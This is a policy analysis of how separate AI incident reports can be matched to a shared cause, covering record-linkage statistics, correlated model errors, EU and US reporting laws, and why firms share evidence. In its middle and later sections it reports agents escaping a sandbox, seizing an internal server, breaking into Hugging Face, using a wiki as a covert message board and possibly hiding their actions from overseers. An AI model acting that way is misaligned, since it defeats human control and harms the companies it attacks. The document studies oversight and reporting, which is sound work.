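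Fellegi and Sunter warned that without independence the weights lose their meaning as probabilities, although they thought linking would still work well if the records contained enough identifying detail. Many later researchers assume independence anyway. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) explains that a model that allows for every combination of fields usually has too many unknowns to estimate. It is safer to use a figure like 53% to rank pairs for human review than to take it literally.

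The same arithmetic can estimate the chance that two reports share a cause, but with a different value of *m*. Reports of one leak should nearly always agree on the week, whereas a faulty tool could cause leaks months apart. If *m* for the week fell from 0.9 to 0.1, agreement on the week would multiply the odds by 5 instead of 45. Disagreement would hardly change the odds of a shared cause, though it would cut the odds that both reports describe the same event by about 90%. An editor therefore needs separate weights for shared causes and for single events, estimated from confirmed examples of each.

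### Record linkage on real incident reports

Drug regulators have used record linkage on incident reports for years. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, holds 44 million reports from 160 countries. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) compares VigiBase's existing matching program with a new one. The existing program adds up weights much as Fellegi and Sunter proposed, while the new one learns from labelled pairs how much each kind of evidence should count. For each program, a doctor checked 100 pairs of drug reports it had flagged as duplicates, and confirmed 41 for the old program and 54 for the new one. For vaccine reports, the doctor confirmed 92 of the new program's 100 pairs. The new program also missed many duplicates, finding between 40% and 86% of the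 known drug pairs, depending on which country's list the researchers used.

The old program did worst in an African country with 19,042 reports. It flagged 42,933 pairs there, and none of the 15 that the doctor checked was a real duplicate. It used worldwide reporting rates to judge how likely a coincidence was, so two reports that shared a locally common drug could get a high score because the drug was rare elsewhere. The new program uses each country's own rates for reports from the same country. It flagged 409 pairs, and 6 of the 15 checked were real duplicates. AI repositories could easily repeat the old program's mistake. A model with few users worldwide might be the usual choice in one country's hospitals, and the fact that two reports from those hospitals named it would then be weak evidence that they shared a cause.

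Identifiers were also unreliable. Some VigiBase reports give the case number from an earlier submission, but in a preliminary check, links based on these numbers were right only about 76% of the time. Some numbers were so generic that two unrelated cases shared one, so Barrett and colleagues accepted only numbers that began with a recognised country prefix. A request number such as 4471 could similarly appear in several cloud companies' logs, so the company's name should be attached to it.

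Large files contain too many pairs of records to examine each pair closely. Two files of 100,000 records each would require ten billion comparisons, so Fellegi and Sunter suggested comparing only records that already share something, such as a similar-sounding surname. VigiBase's programs compare only reports that share a drug and a broad class of reaction. An AI repository that compared only reports naming the same model would never have compared Hugging Face's account of 16 July 2026 with OpenAI's, because Hugging Face didn't know which model was involved. A repository should probably run several such searches, for example by victim, tool and network address as well as by model.

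### Patterns across thousands of reports

A faulty tool could cause leaks at dozens of firms without any two reports sharing a telling detail, so the pattern might show up only in the totals. Drug regulators look for such patterns with the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) developed using the UK's database of suspected side effects. The PRR compares the share of one drug's reports that concern a particular reaction with the same share for other drugs. The table below applies this comparison to a lookup tool, using invented data.

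| | Wrong customer's record | Other failures | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tool | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| All other tools | 80 | 3,920 | 4,000 |

Wrong records make up 12 of the lookup tool's 60 reports (20%) and 80 of the other tools' 4,000 reports (2%), so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 20/2 = 10. Evans and colleagues defined a signal, meaning a pattern that deserves investigation, as at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared score of at least 4. The chi-squared test measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. The lookup tool scores about 86 on this test and easily meets all three criteria.

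A tool that fetches customers' records has far more opportunity to return the wrong customer's record than a calculator does. Drug data has a similar problem, because patients who take a heart drug already have heart disease. When Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 new drugs, they found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17% needed further evaluation.

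It helps to compare a tool with similar tools. If 400 of the other tools' reports concern rival lookup tools, and 60 of those describe a wrong record, the rivals' share is 15%, and comparing against them lowers the PRR from 10 to 1.3. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) finds that analysing subgroups improves results in large international databases but may not in small ones. The AI Incident Database has only a few thousand reports, so its subgroups would often be too small to use.

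Publicity can inflate the ratio. If a newspaper covers the hotel's leak and 30 more customers report receiving wrong records from the same tool, the PRR rises from 10 to 23 even though the tool has not become worse. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists social media, court cases and regulators' own actions among the other influences on who reports.

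Missing usage figures are harder to deal with. Sixty reports could come from a thousand lookups or a hundred million, and the PRR would be the same. The PRR can also rise when a product improves. If the supplier repaired a fault behind 40 of the 48 other failures, the PRR would jump from 10 to 30 with no more leaks than before. A tool that was ten times as likely to fail in every way would have the same mix of failures, and so the same PRR. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* therefore warns against using such ratios to rank drugs by risk or to estimate how common a reaction is, unless there are enough data on how many people take the drug. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) proposes a different formula, which would give about 12 for the lookup tool, but it doesn't account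 for the missing number of lookups either.

Duplicate reports can create a signal from very few incidents. If the lookup tool's 12 reports described only two leaks, each reported six times, removing the duplicates would leave a PRR of 2 and only two cases, below the three-case minimum for a signal. Record linkage therefore has to come before calculating the PRR.

Monitoring changes over time might suit AI better, since a supplier can introduce a fault for every customer in one update. EMA describes a similar method for detecting manufacturing problems, which tests whether recent reports about a product have suddenly increased. It cautions that there has been little study of how well this works, and that growing use, publicity and duplicate reports can all cause the same increase.

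Despite these faults, the method does find real problems. According to PharmTech's *EMA database aids safety monitoring*, EMA tested statistical screening on past data and found that it could have detected about 54% of important side effects earlier than routine monitoring did. However, *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that nobody had verified the vast majority of the signals that researchers published from such analyses in those years. Some may well be real, but if a repository issued PRRs for AI tools and nobody followed them up, companies would similarly be left with many unresolved suspicions.

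### Why unrelated models make the same mistakes

Suppose the insurer's agent ran on a different developer's model from the hotel chain's and used a different tool. Each agent has to find a customer called García, finds two, and picks the first. The leaks would look alike, but they would share no common event and perhaps no component. Any model might make this mistake when the request is ambiguous.

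Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen at random. In data from another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models, pairing only those from different developers, and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

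In record-linkage terms, these findings raise *u* for "made the same mistake", which is the probability that two unrelated models make the same mistake. Suppose two models give the same ten wrong answers, the questions are independent, and models with a common base agree on 97% of their errors. If unrelated models agreed only by chance, the ten answers would multiply the odds of a common base by about 44,000. With the measured agreement of 60% between unrelated models, they multiply the odds by only about 120.

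Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question. Some of the questions were ambiguous, but difficulty explained only a small part of the overlap. Kohli estimates that the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones, using the formula *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of models and *r* is their average error correlation. With *r* = 0.391, this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive.

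Choosing a model from another family helps less than one might expect. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate at which both err on the same case is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used simple classifiers that read models' internal activity, and measured an error correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With independent errors, two models that each fail in 20% of cases would both fail in 4% of cases. At a correlation of 0.36 they would both fail in 9.8%, and at 0.26 still in 8.2%. In the paper's data, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of classifier, the rate was slightly higher across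 families than within them.

All of these are tests with fixed answers, and agents in use have many more ways to go wrong. The form of the task also matters a great deal. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found some open-ended mathematics and coding problems that none could solve. It also found some difficult science questions that no model got right when the models had to write their own answers, but almost none when they could choose from a list. These percentages don't directly give a value of *u* for leaks by customer-service agents, but they do make it unsafe to assume that two agents that failed in the same way must have something unusual in common.

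### From a signal to a cause

Investigators can start by looking for a component that both systems were using when they failed. A shared component is stronger evidence if it is rare and both agent traces show the error arising there. Similar behaviour can suggest a common component but can't confirm it. Kim and colleagues found that two Meta models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both erred, which made sense because one was based on the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed 99.87% of the time, yet the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Only the companies' own records could confirm whether the two models were related.

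The investigators test whether the component matters by repeating the requests that led to the hotel's and the insurer's leaks, using made-up customers and changing one part at a time. They should include an unrelated model, because many models may make the same mistake. The results below are invented.

| Model | Tool | Leaks in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The firms' model | The firms' lookup tool | 15 |
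| The firms' model | A different tool | 0 |
| Unrelated model | The firms' lookup tool | 14 |
| Unrelated model | A different tool | 1 |

Here the leak rate varies with the tool. If all four combinations had leaked equally often, the most likely explanation would be the task itself or the instructions that both firms gave their agents, and replacing either supplier would not help. The tests need to use requests from both firms, because a fault that explains the hotel's leak may not explain the insurer's.

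The last kind of evidence is a repair that stops the failures, though a quiet period after a repair can be luck. If leaks had been arriving at random about twice a month, a useless repair would still have a 14% chance of being followed by a month without leaks. The chance of three months without leaks would be about 0.2%. Reports may also stop because newspapers have lost interest, so investigators should count wrong records in the tool's logs instead of complaints.

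The repair also has to target one suspected cause. If both firms install a filter that blocks any message containing another customer's address, the leaks will stop whether the fault lies in the model, the tool or the instructions. Correcting only the row that the lookup tool returns is a much better test. It also helps that firms often install updates on different dates. If the leaks stop at the hotel chain in March and at the insurer in May, each just after its own update, coincidence is unlikely.

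Even a successful repair may reveal only one of several causes. For example, isolating Anthropic's tests would have stopped the incidents without correcting the models' biased reasoning.

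## Do reporting laws produce records that can be matched?

Reporting laws have so far seldom produced records that can be matched. The methods for finding a shared cause all need reports to compare, and the main AI reporting laws produce few. These laws apply to high-risk uses or to the most powerful models, usually after serious harm, and they mostly collect one company's account. The Hugging Face break-in led to a report to the EU's regulator but none to California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

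### Who has to report, and when

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models that other products build on. Three US states have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models.

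| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system; deployers tell the provider first | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority | National authority tells the European Commission |
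| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Possible with countries that have confidentiality agreements |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police | The state may pass reports to other state bodies and the federal government |
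| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | Varies, with limits on some information about internal use |

Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) finds that the three states define a critical safety incident identically. Reports from different states would therefore at least concern the same kinds of event. But California and the EU set different size thresholds. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) puts California's at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, ten times the EU's. A model between the two thresholds could fall under the EU's duty but not California's.

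Only some of these duties apply today. California's began in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's begin in January 2027. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Article 73's starting date is less clear. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* gives August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for most uses. Postponing those rules would leave little or nothing to report under Article 73 in the meantime.

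On paper, the EU has the best arrangement for matching. Suppose an employer finds that its recruitment software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. The employer tells the software's provider, the provider reports to a national authority, and the authority tells the Commission. If the software runs on a general-purpose model, the model's developer may also report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, so both reports would reach the same institution. But Article 73 doesn't require the provider to tell the developer, who may never hear about the problem.

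Starting with the supplier suits how people already complain. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency.

The invented leaks at the hotel chain and the insurer would probably not be reportable under any of these laws, because nobody died and a customer-service agent is not normally a high-risk system. The model's developer might have to report a leak under Article 55 if it infringed privacy rights, but neither firm would have to tell the developer about it. EU privacy law would probably require both firms to notify a data-protection authority. They would have to describe the people and data affected, but could leave out the model and the lookup tool.

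### What the official forms collect

The European Commission has published two report templates. The template for Article 73 is a draft from September 2025. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the draft's five sections, which include administrative information and details of the system and the incident. The accompanying draft guidance (European Commission, 2025) excludes reports under Article 55, for which the Commission issued a separate template in November 2025. That template follows the reporting commitment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

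The code is voluntary, but its list of what a report should contain is better for matching than the OECD's mandatory criteria. The list includes the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and an analysis of the root cause. A complete report on the July break-in would have named Hugging Face, the models and the period, but not necessarily the server name or the storage account, the details that made a coincidence implausible. The code also sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm, whereas Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days.

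Reports under the state laws can be much less detailed. Arnold and Llerena say the laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. News coverage of the break-in shows how unreliable such a record could be. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says two models escaped in late July, but the intrusion at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg count of three models.

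### The Hugging Face break-in in California

At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, that it did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and that the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought that the break-in might meet the first two conditions but that the third would be the hardest to meet.

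They also pointed out that outsiders didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood Research's report describing such attempts appeared 16 days after Snow gave the state's view. The third condition may still have excluded the break-in, but the order of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law, that a developer or regulator often needs the facts from a report to decide whether the law requires one.

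California therefore had no report from OpenAI. SB 53 also lets members of the public file reports, so Hugging Face could have tried to file one, but the state would have had nothing to match it with. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation, which may produce much better evidence than a short report would have. But he could open it only because the companies had already made the match public.

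An earlier version of the law might have covered more incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one change to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. After the break-in, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law.

### The same break-in in the EU

OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the break-in caused no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure and arguably none of the other harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Commission guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this break-in was reportable and that future ones may not be. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin,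 2026) reports that other lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act. If those lawyers are right, the Act would miss most of the agent incidents of 2026, because the incidents happened during developers' tests and research.

OpenAI's report was useful for matching even if the law didn't require it, because the AI Office could compare it with Hugging Face's public disclosure and ask OpenAI for missing details. Fischer and Presta say that the office found the disclosure insufficient and began investigating. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the rules' first enforcement test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

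The two companies had already connected their records by July, so the AI Office could add most by comparing the break-in with OpenAI's other incidents, but its file on those is incomplete. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no report on its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, a public software registry. The outside researchers who revealed the activity said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this. OpenAI had also not reported a German-language website that its agents had used as a message board, probably the wiki that Fortune described. An official with only the Hugging Face report would see a single break-in and could miss signs of a pattern that began months earlier.

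Shorter deadlines would have made no difference in July. The time limits start when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI announced its responsibility one day after recognising the connection with Hugging Face. Shorter deadlines would have helped in the Medicare case if OpenAI had been required to report to the Australian government. OpenAI emailed the agency at least 29 days after recording that break-in. A 15-day limit would have saved at least 14 days, and a 72-hour limit at least 26. Neither limit would have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to find the break-in.

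A broader reporting trigger might have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server. The takeover appears to fit the definition of a control incident that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, which covers events during evaluation even if they affect nobody outside the company. A law with that definition and New York's deadline would have required OpenAI to report by 8 July, three days before the intrusion at Hugging Face. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that unidentified agents had attacked it, an official who had read both accounts would have had good reason to call OpenAI.

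### Where the regimes diverge

Wei and Heim's framework helps explain why these laws produce such different records. It has seven dimensions: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. The EU and state laws are the same on two of these, since reporting is mandatory and the company gives its name to the authorities.

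The EU and state laws differ most in the types of incident they cover. Wei and Heim distinguish safety, security and rights incidents. The EU's single definition covers both safety and rights, but the states' definition has no category for rights. A biased recruitment tool used in Milan and Chicago could therefore produce a record in Italy but none under Illinois's SB 315, leaving the Italian authorities with no corresponding record to compare.

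The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires that harm has occurred, so it excludes near misses. Three of the states' four categories also require harm. The federal agencies' guidance includes near misses, but it is voluntary.

The laws also leave out most of the people who could supply a linked report. Wei and Heim write that air traffic staff in the United States supplied 7% of all reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and added information to another 7% that duplicated other sources. The duplicates are more relevant here because they gave investigators a second view of events they already knew about. Outside testing firms could often supply such a second view for AI agents. Fischer and Presta describe a test by an outside lab in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked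 about it. The lab presumably had its own records of the test, but none of the laws in the table requires such a lab to report.

A reporting law's goal affects what reporters write. Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems succeed both at learning from accidents and at holding companies responsible, because the two goals tend to need opposite designs. According to Hunton, the Commission wants Article 73 to detect risks early and increase accountability. Failing to report can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. A company therefore has reason to file a report with as little detail as possible.

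The last dimension is what happens after a report, which determines whether anyone gets the chance to match it. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident across the industry. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict sharing what they learn from assessments of internal use, since those assessments may matter most to national security. California receives summaries of such assessments every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries are confidential and concern catastrophic risks, so they could easily contain no mention of any particular incident.

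Unclear wording adds to the differences. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, says that many terms in the EU's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, and that industry has widely criticised this. Two companies could therefore disagree about whether to report the same kind of incident. Evidence from data breaches suggests that companies use such gaps. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws, some of which exempted thefts of encrypted data. Under those laws, companies didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

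### Wider reporting and its costs

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. The broader reporting would cover most of the agent incidents of 2026, and the investigations would give somebody a reason to examine both organisations' records.

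The most serious objection is the volume of reports. Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can flood a system with reports of doubtful use, and they cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. At that ratio, a regulator receiving 20 reports a year would also receive about 6,000 near-miss reports, and the number of pairs to compare would rise from 190 to about 18 million. Software can discard most of those pairs only if the reports contain reliable fields to filter on, and existing state reports do not.

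A regulator could start with a narrower group, such as near misses in which an agent got past at least one control or reached an outside system. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving agencies limited power to change the list of reportable events, so they can drop a type of event once they understand it.

Cost is easier to manage. For incidents that don't need an urgent response, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, or a simple notice followed by a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. They also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. That would save work but make matching almost impossible. A line such as "four attempts to reach outside systems this quarter" has no date, victim or model to compare. If a regulator accepts combined reports, it should at least require the company to keep a separate record of each event and produce it on request.

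Early reports can also fix the wrong explanation in people's minds, as Anthropic's first account of its July cases could have done. Waiting has drawbacks too. OpenAI did not tell Australia about the Medicare break-in until it had finished its own investigation, and Fischer and Presta report that it has since apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner. Article 73 already permits an incomplete first report. A first notice could leave the cause blank and still give the times, accounts and network addresses, which are more useful than the cause for finding the other half of the evidence and less likely to need revision.

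Independent investigation would also reduce the influence of a company's first explanation. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face case because OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI limited the period they could examine, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Those limits prevented them from examining earlier episodes for a shared cause.

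Wei and Heim, like CSET, point to the US National Transportation Safety Board as a model. The board has no regulatory power, and it lets outside parties join its investigations, which gives them access to the evidence and so a reason to cooperate. An AI equivalent could bring a developer and an affected company into the same investigation. It would be expensive, so GovAI's threshold for sufficiently serious cases would have to be high.

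### Federal and cross-border plans

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out of a test, according to Fischer and Presta. The federal government and several others took steps towards sharing incident reports in the last four months of 2026, but most of these are still promises.

| Initiative | Status in early December 2026 | What it could add to matching |
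|---|---|---|
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Published in October; voluntary | Federal channels that accept incidents and near misses |
| White House task force | Designing a reporting process | One route for breaches, hacks and other incidents |
| Singapore's pilot | Proposed in October | Reports from deployers and other users in several countries |
| Paris Call | Signed in November | Alerts about serious incidents between countries and companies |
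| US–China incident channel | Announced in September | Contact between governments when an agent crosses the border |

The White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that in October it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. The federal practices already provide channels to the three agencies, but the agencies list severity scores as future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists incident information sharing, and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users, as future work. If the task force builds a separate process before NIST has settled these questions, the federal government could receive two reports of the same incident in different forms.

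Singapore's proposal would fill a gap that all the laws leave. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes the plan that the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, put to other leaders on 28 October. Governments, businesses and other users would report serious failures and near misses, including those below existing legal thresholds. Participants would first agree on categories and on the details to record, then test secure ways to exchange reports. Agreeing on what to record before exchanging reports is sensible, and a regulator that has only developers' reports needs users' reports too. But Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised only further talks among experts. They gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

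Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call, which commits them to share alerts about serious incidents but gives few specifics. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines. It also reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so an alert about one of Google's models would have to come from someone else.

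The channel between the United States and China, which Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), could help when one country finds an agent in its systems and can't tell whether a company, a criminal or a government is running it. Sharing evidence would also be hardest there, because the logs that identify an agent can reveal how a country defends its networks.

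Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act already lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena think the United States should use this provision. Under such an agreement, the AI Office could have sent OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in to an American agency, even though California's law did not require OpenAI to file one there.

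## Why would an organisation share evidence of its own failure?

Reporting laws cover few AI incidents, so most of the evidence for matching has to come from companies that choose to share it. A company that shares may receive the other party's evidence in return, and it can give its own account before somebody else does. A company that thinks it is blameless has an extra reason to share. If the invented hotel chain believes that the lookup tool returned the wrong guest, it will gladly show its logs to anyone who asks. The cloud company that sells the tool will be less keen to share its logs, but matching needs both sets.

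Suppose that disclosing the fault would cost the cloud company $2 million in legal fees and lost customers, and that hiding it would cost $10 million if outsiders found out. Leaving aside conscience and any benefit from sharing, disclosure is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is above 20%. A safe harbour is a legal promise that reporting an incident will not count against the reporter, within stated limits. If it halved the cost of disclosure, the threshold would fall to 10%. Better attribution would also encourage disclosure, by making discovery more likely.

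OpenAI's conduct in 2026 loosely fits this picture. It quickly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public, but took much longer to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in, which the agency had not noticed. OpenAI wanted to finish its own investigation first, so the delay doesn't prove that it was weighing the odds of being found out. Companies also disclose failures without a safe harbour. OpenAI published six more incidents in September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) and introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues.

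### What companies have to fear

| Deterrent | What a company might fear | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Victims use the shared evidence to prove fault | Common after data breaches; little to go on for AI exchanges |
| Regulators | A disclosure leads to an investigation or a fine | Investigations followed OpenAI's disclosures |
| Loss of legal privilege | Opponents obtain an internal analysis | Court rulings on data-breach reports |
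| Competition law | Authorities treat talks between rivals as collusion | Mostly assertion |
| Reputation | Customers leave and politicians complain | Public criticism, but no measure of lost business |
| Contracts | A customer or supplier sues over broken confidentiality | Mostly assertion |

Investigations in the EU and California followed OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face break-in, and a lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that saying less is safer. But the investigations don't show that any company has kept quiet for that reason. OpenAI did not report its agents' activity on RubyGems to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Medicare break-in to the office. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that uncertainty about what the law covers may partly explain this, which is different from fear of punishment. The data-breach laws that Wei and Heim describe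 provide better evidence that companies avoid disclosure, because companies used an exemption in those laws to avoid reporting thefts that plainly put customers at risk.

Legal privilege lets a company withhold from its opponents its confidential communications with its lawyers and much of what it prepares for a lawsuit. Showing a document to outsiders can end that protection. In 2020 a US federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on the bank's 2019 data breach, although the bank's lawyers had overseen the work. The court concluded that the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. It also noted that the bank had given copies to regulators and its accountant.

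Privilege is less of an obstacle to matching than it sounds, because it doesn't cover the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo about who was to blame for the hotel's leak may be privileged, but the log entry for 14:02 generally isn't. Two companies can often match incidents using times, request numbers and hashed credentials, without sharing their lawyers' analysis. Privilege is a bigger obstacle when investigators want to know why the incident happened, because the best explanation may be in the document the lawyers commissioned.

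Competition law is relevant because an exchange brings rivals together in private to discuss their products. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by large AI developers, built its own exchange with antitrust compliance in mind. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the forum's director told a US House subcommittee that companies need clearer guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export-control law. He also wanted to know when information that companies volunteer to government agencies could become public. The testimony shows that companies are uncertain, but it gives no example of an authority punishing anyone for sharing safety information.

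The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) claims that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear penalties, rivals or lawsuits, but it offers no cases or figures. The Forum's members decide for themselves whether to share, so they may well be right about their own motives, but they would also benefit from legal protection whether or not it led to more sharing.

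Contracts may matter more to smaller firms. The cloud company has probably promised each customer to keep its records confidential, so sending the hotel's lookups to an exchange could breach its agreement with the hotel. The two companies can solve this by agreeing in advance what either may share after an incident, but that won't help if the evidence also includes a third company's records.

### Six developers and a private channel

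The Forum's exchange began in March 2025 with a voluntary agreement, which all six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed. They share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and about threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. They also share information about what the Forum calls capabilities of concern, which include offensive hacking, autonomy and help with biological weapons.

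Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. These include improving threat detection with indicators and profiles of attackers, so one member could search its logs for a network address that another had shared. The rules permit some matching, though the agreement is not mainly about incidents.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that concentrating on a few serious risks brings together the teams that can fix them and spares those teams irrelevant reports. Six companies also form only 15 pairs, so the people involved can get to know one another. But most of the organisations whose evidence could complete a match are not members. In the invented hotel case, the model's developer might be a member, but the hotel chain, the insurer and the cloud company would not be.

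Hugging Face was not a member in July 2026 either. Even if it had been, the break-in would not have fitted the Forum's categories well, because the agents were attacking a company's servers and not another developer's model. Although OpenAI and Anthropic were both members, Anthropic says OpenAI's public announcement prompted it to search its own records. The Forum's private channel may have carried useful details afterwards.

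The exchange's results are hard to judge from outside. The Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. According to the later brief, the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms. Neither document gives the number of reports or describes an improvement that followed from one, and the results of MITRE's AI Incident Sharing are hard to judge for the same reason. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring how to involve governments.

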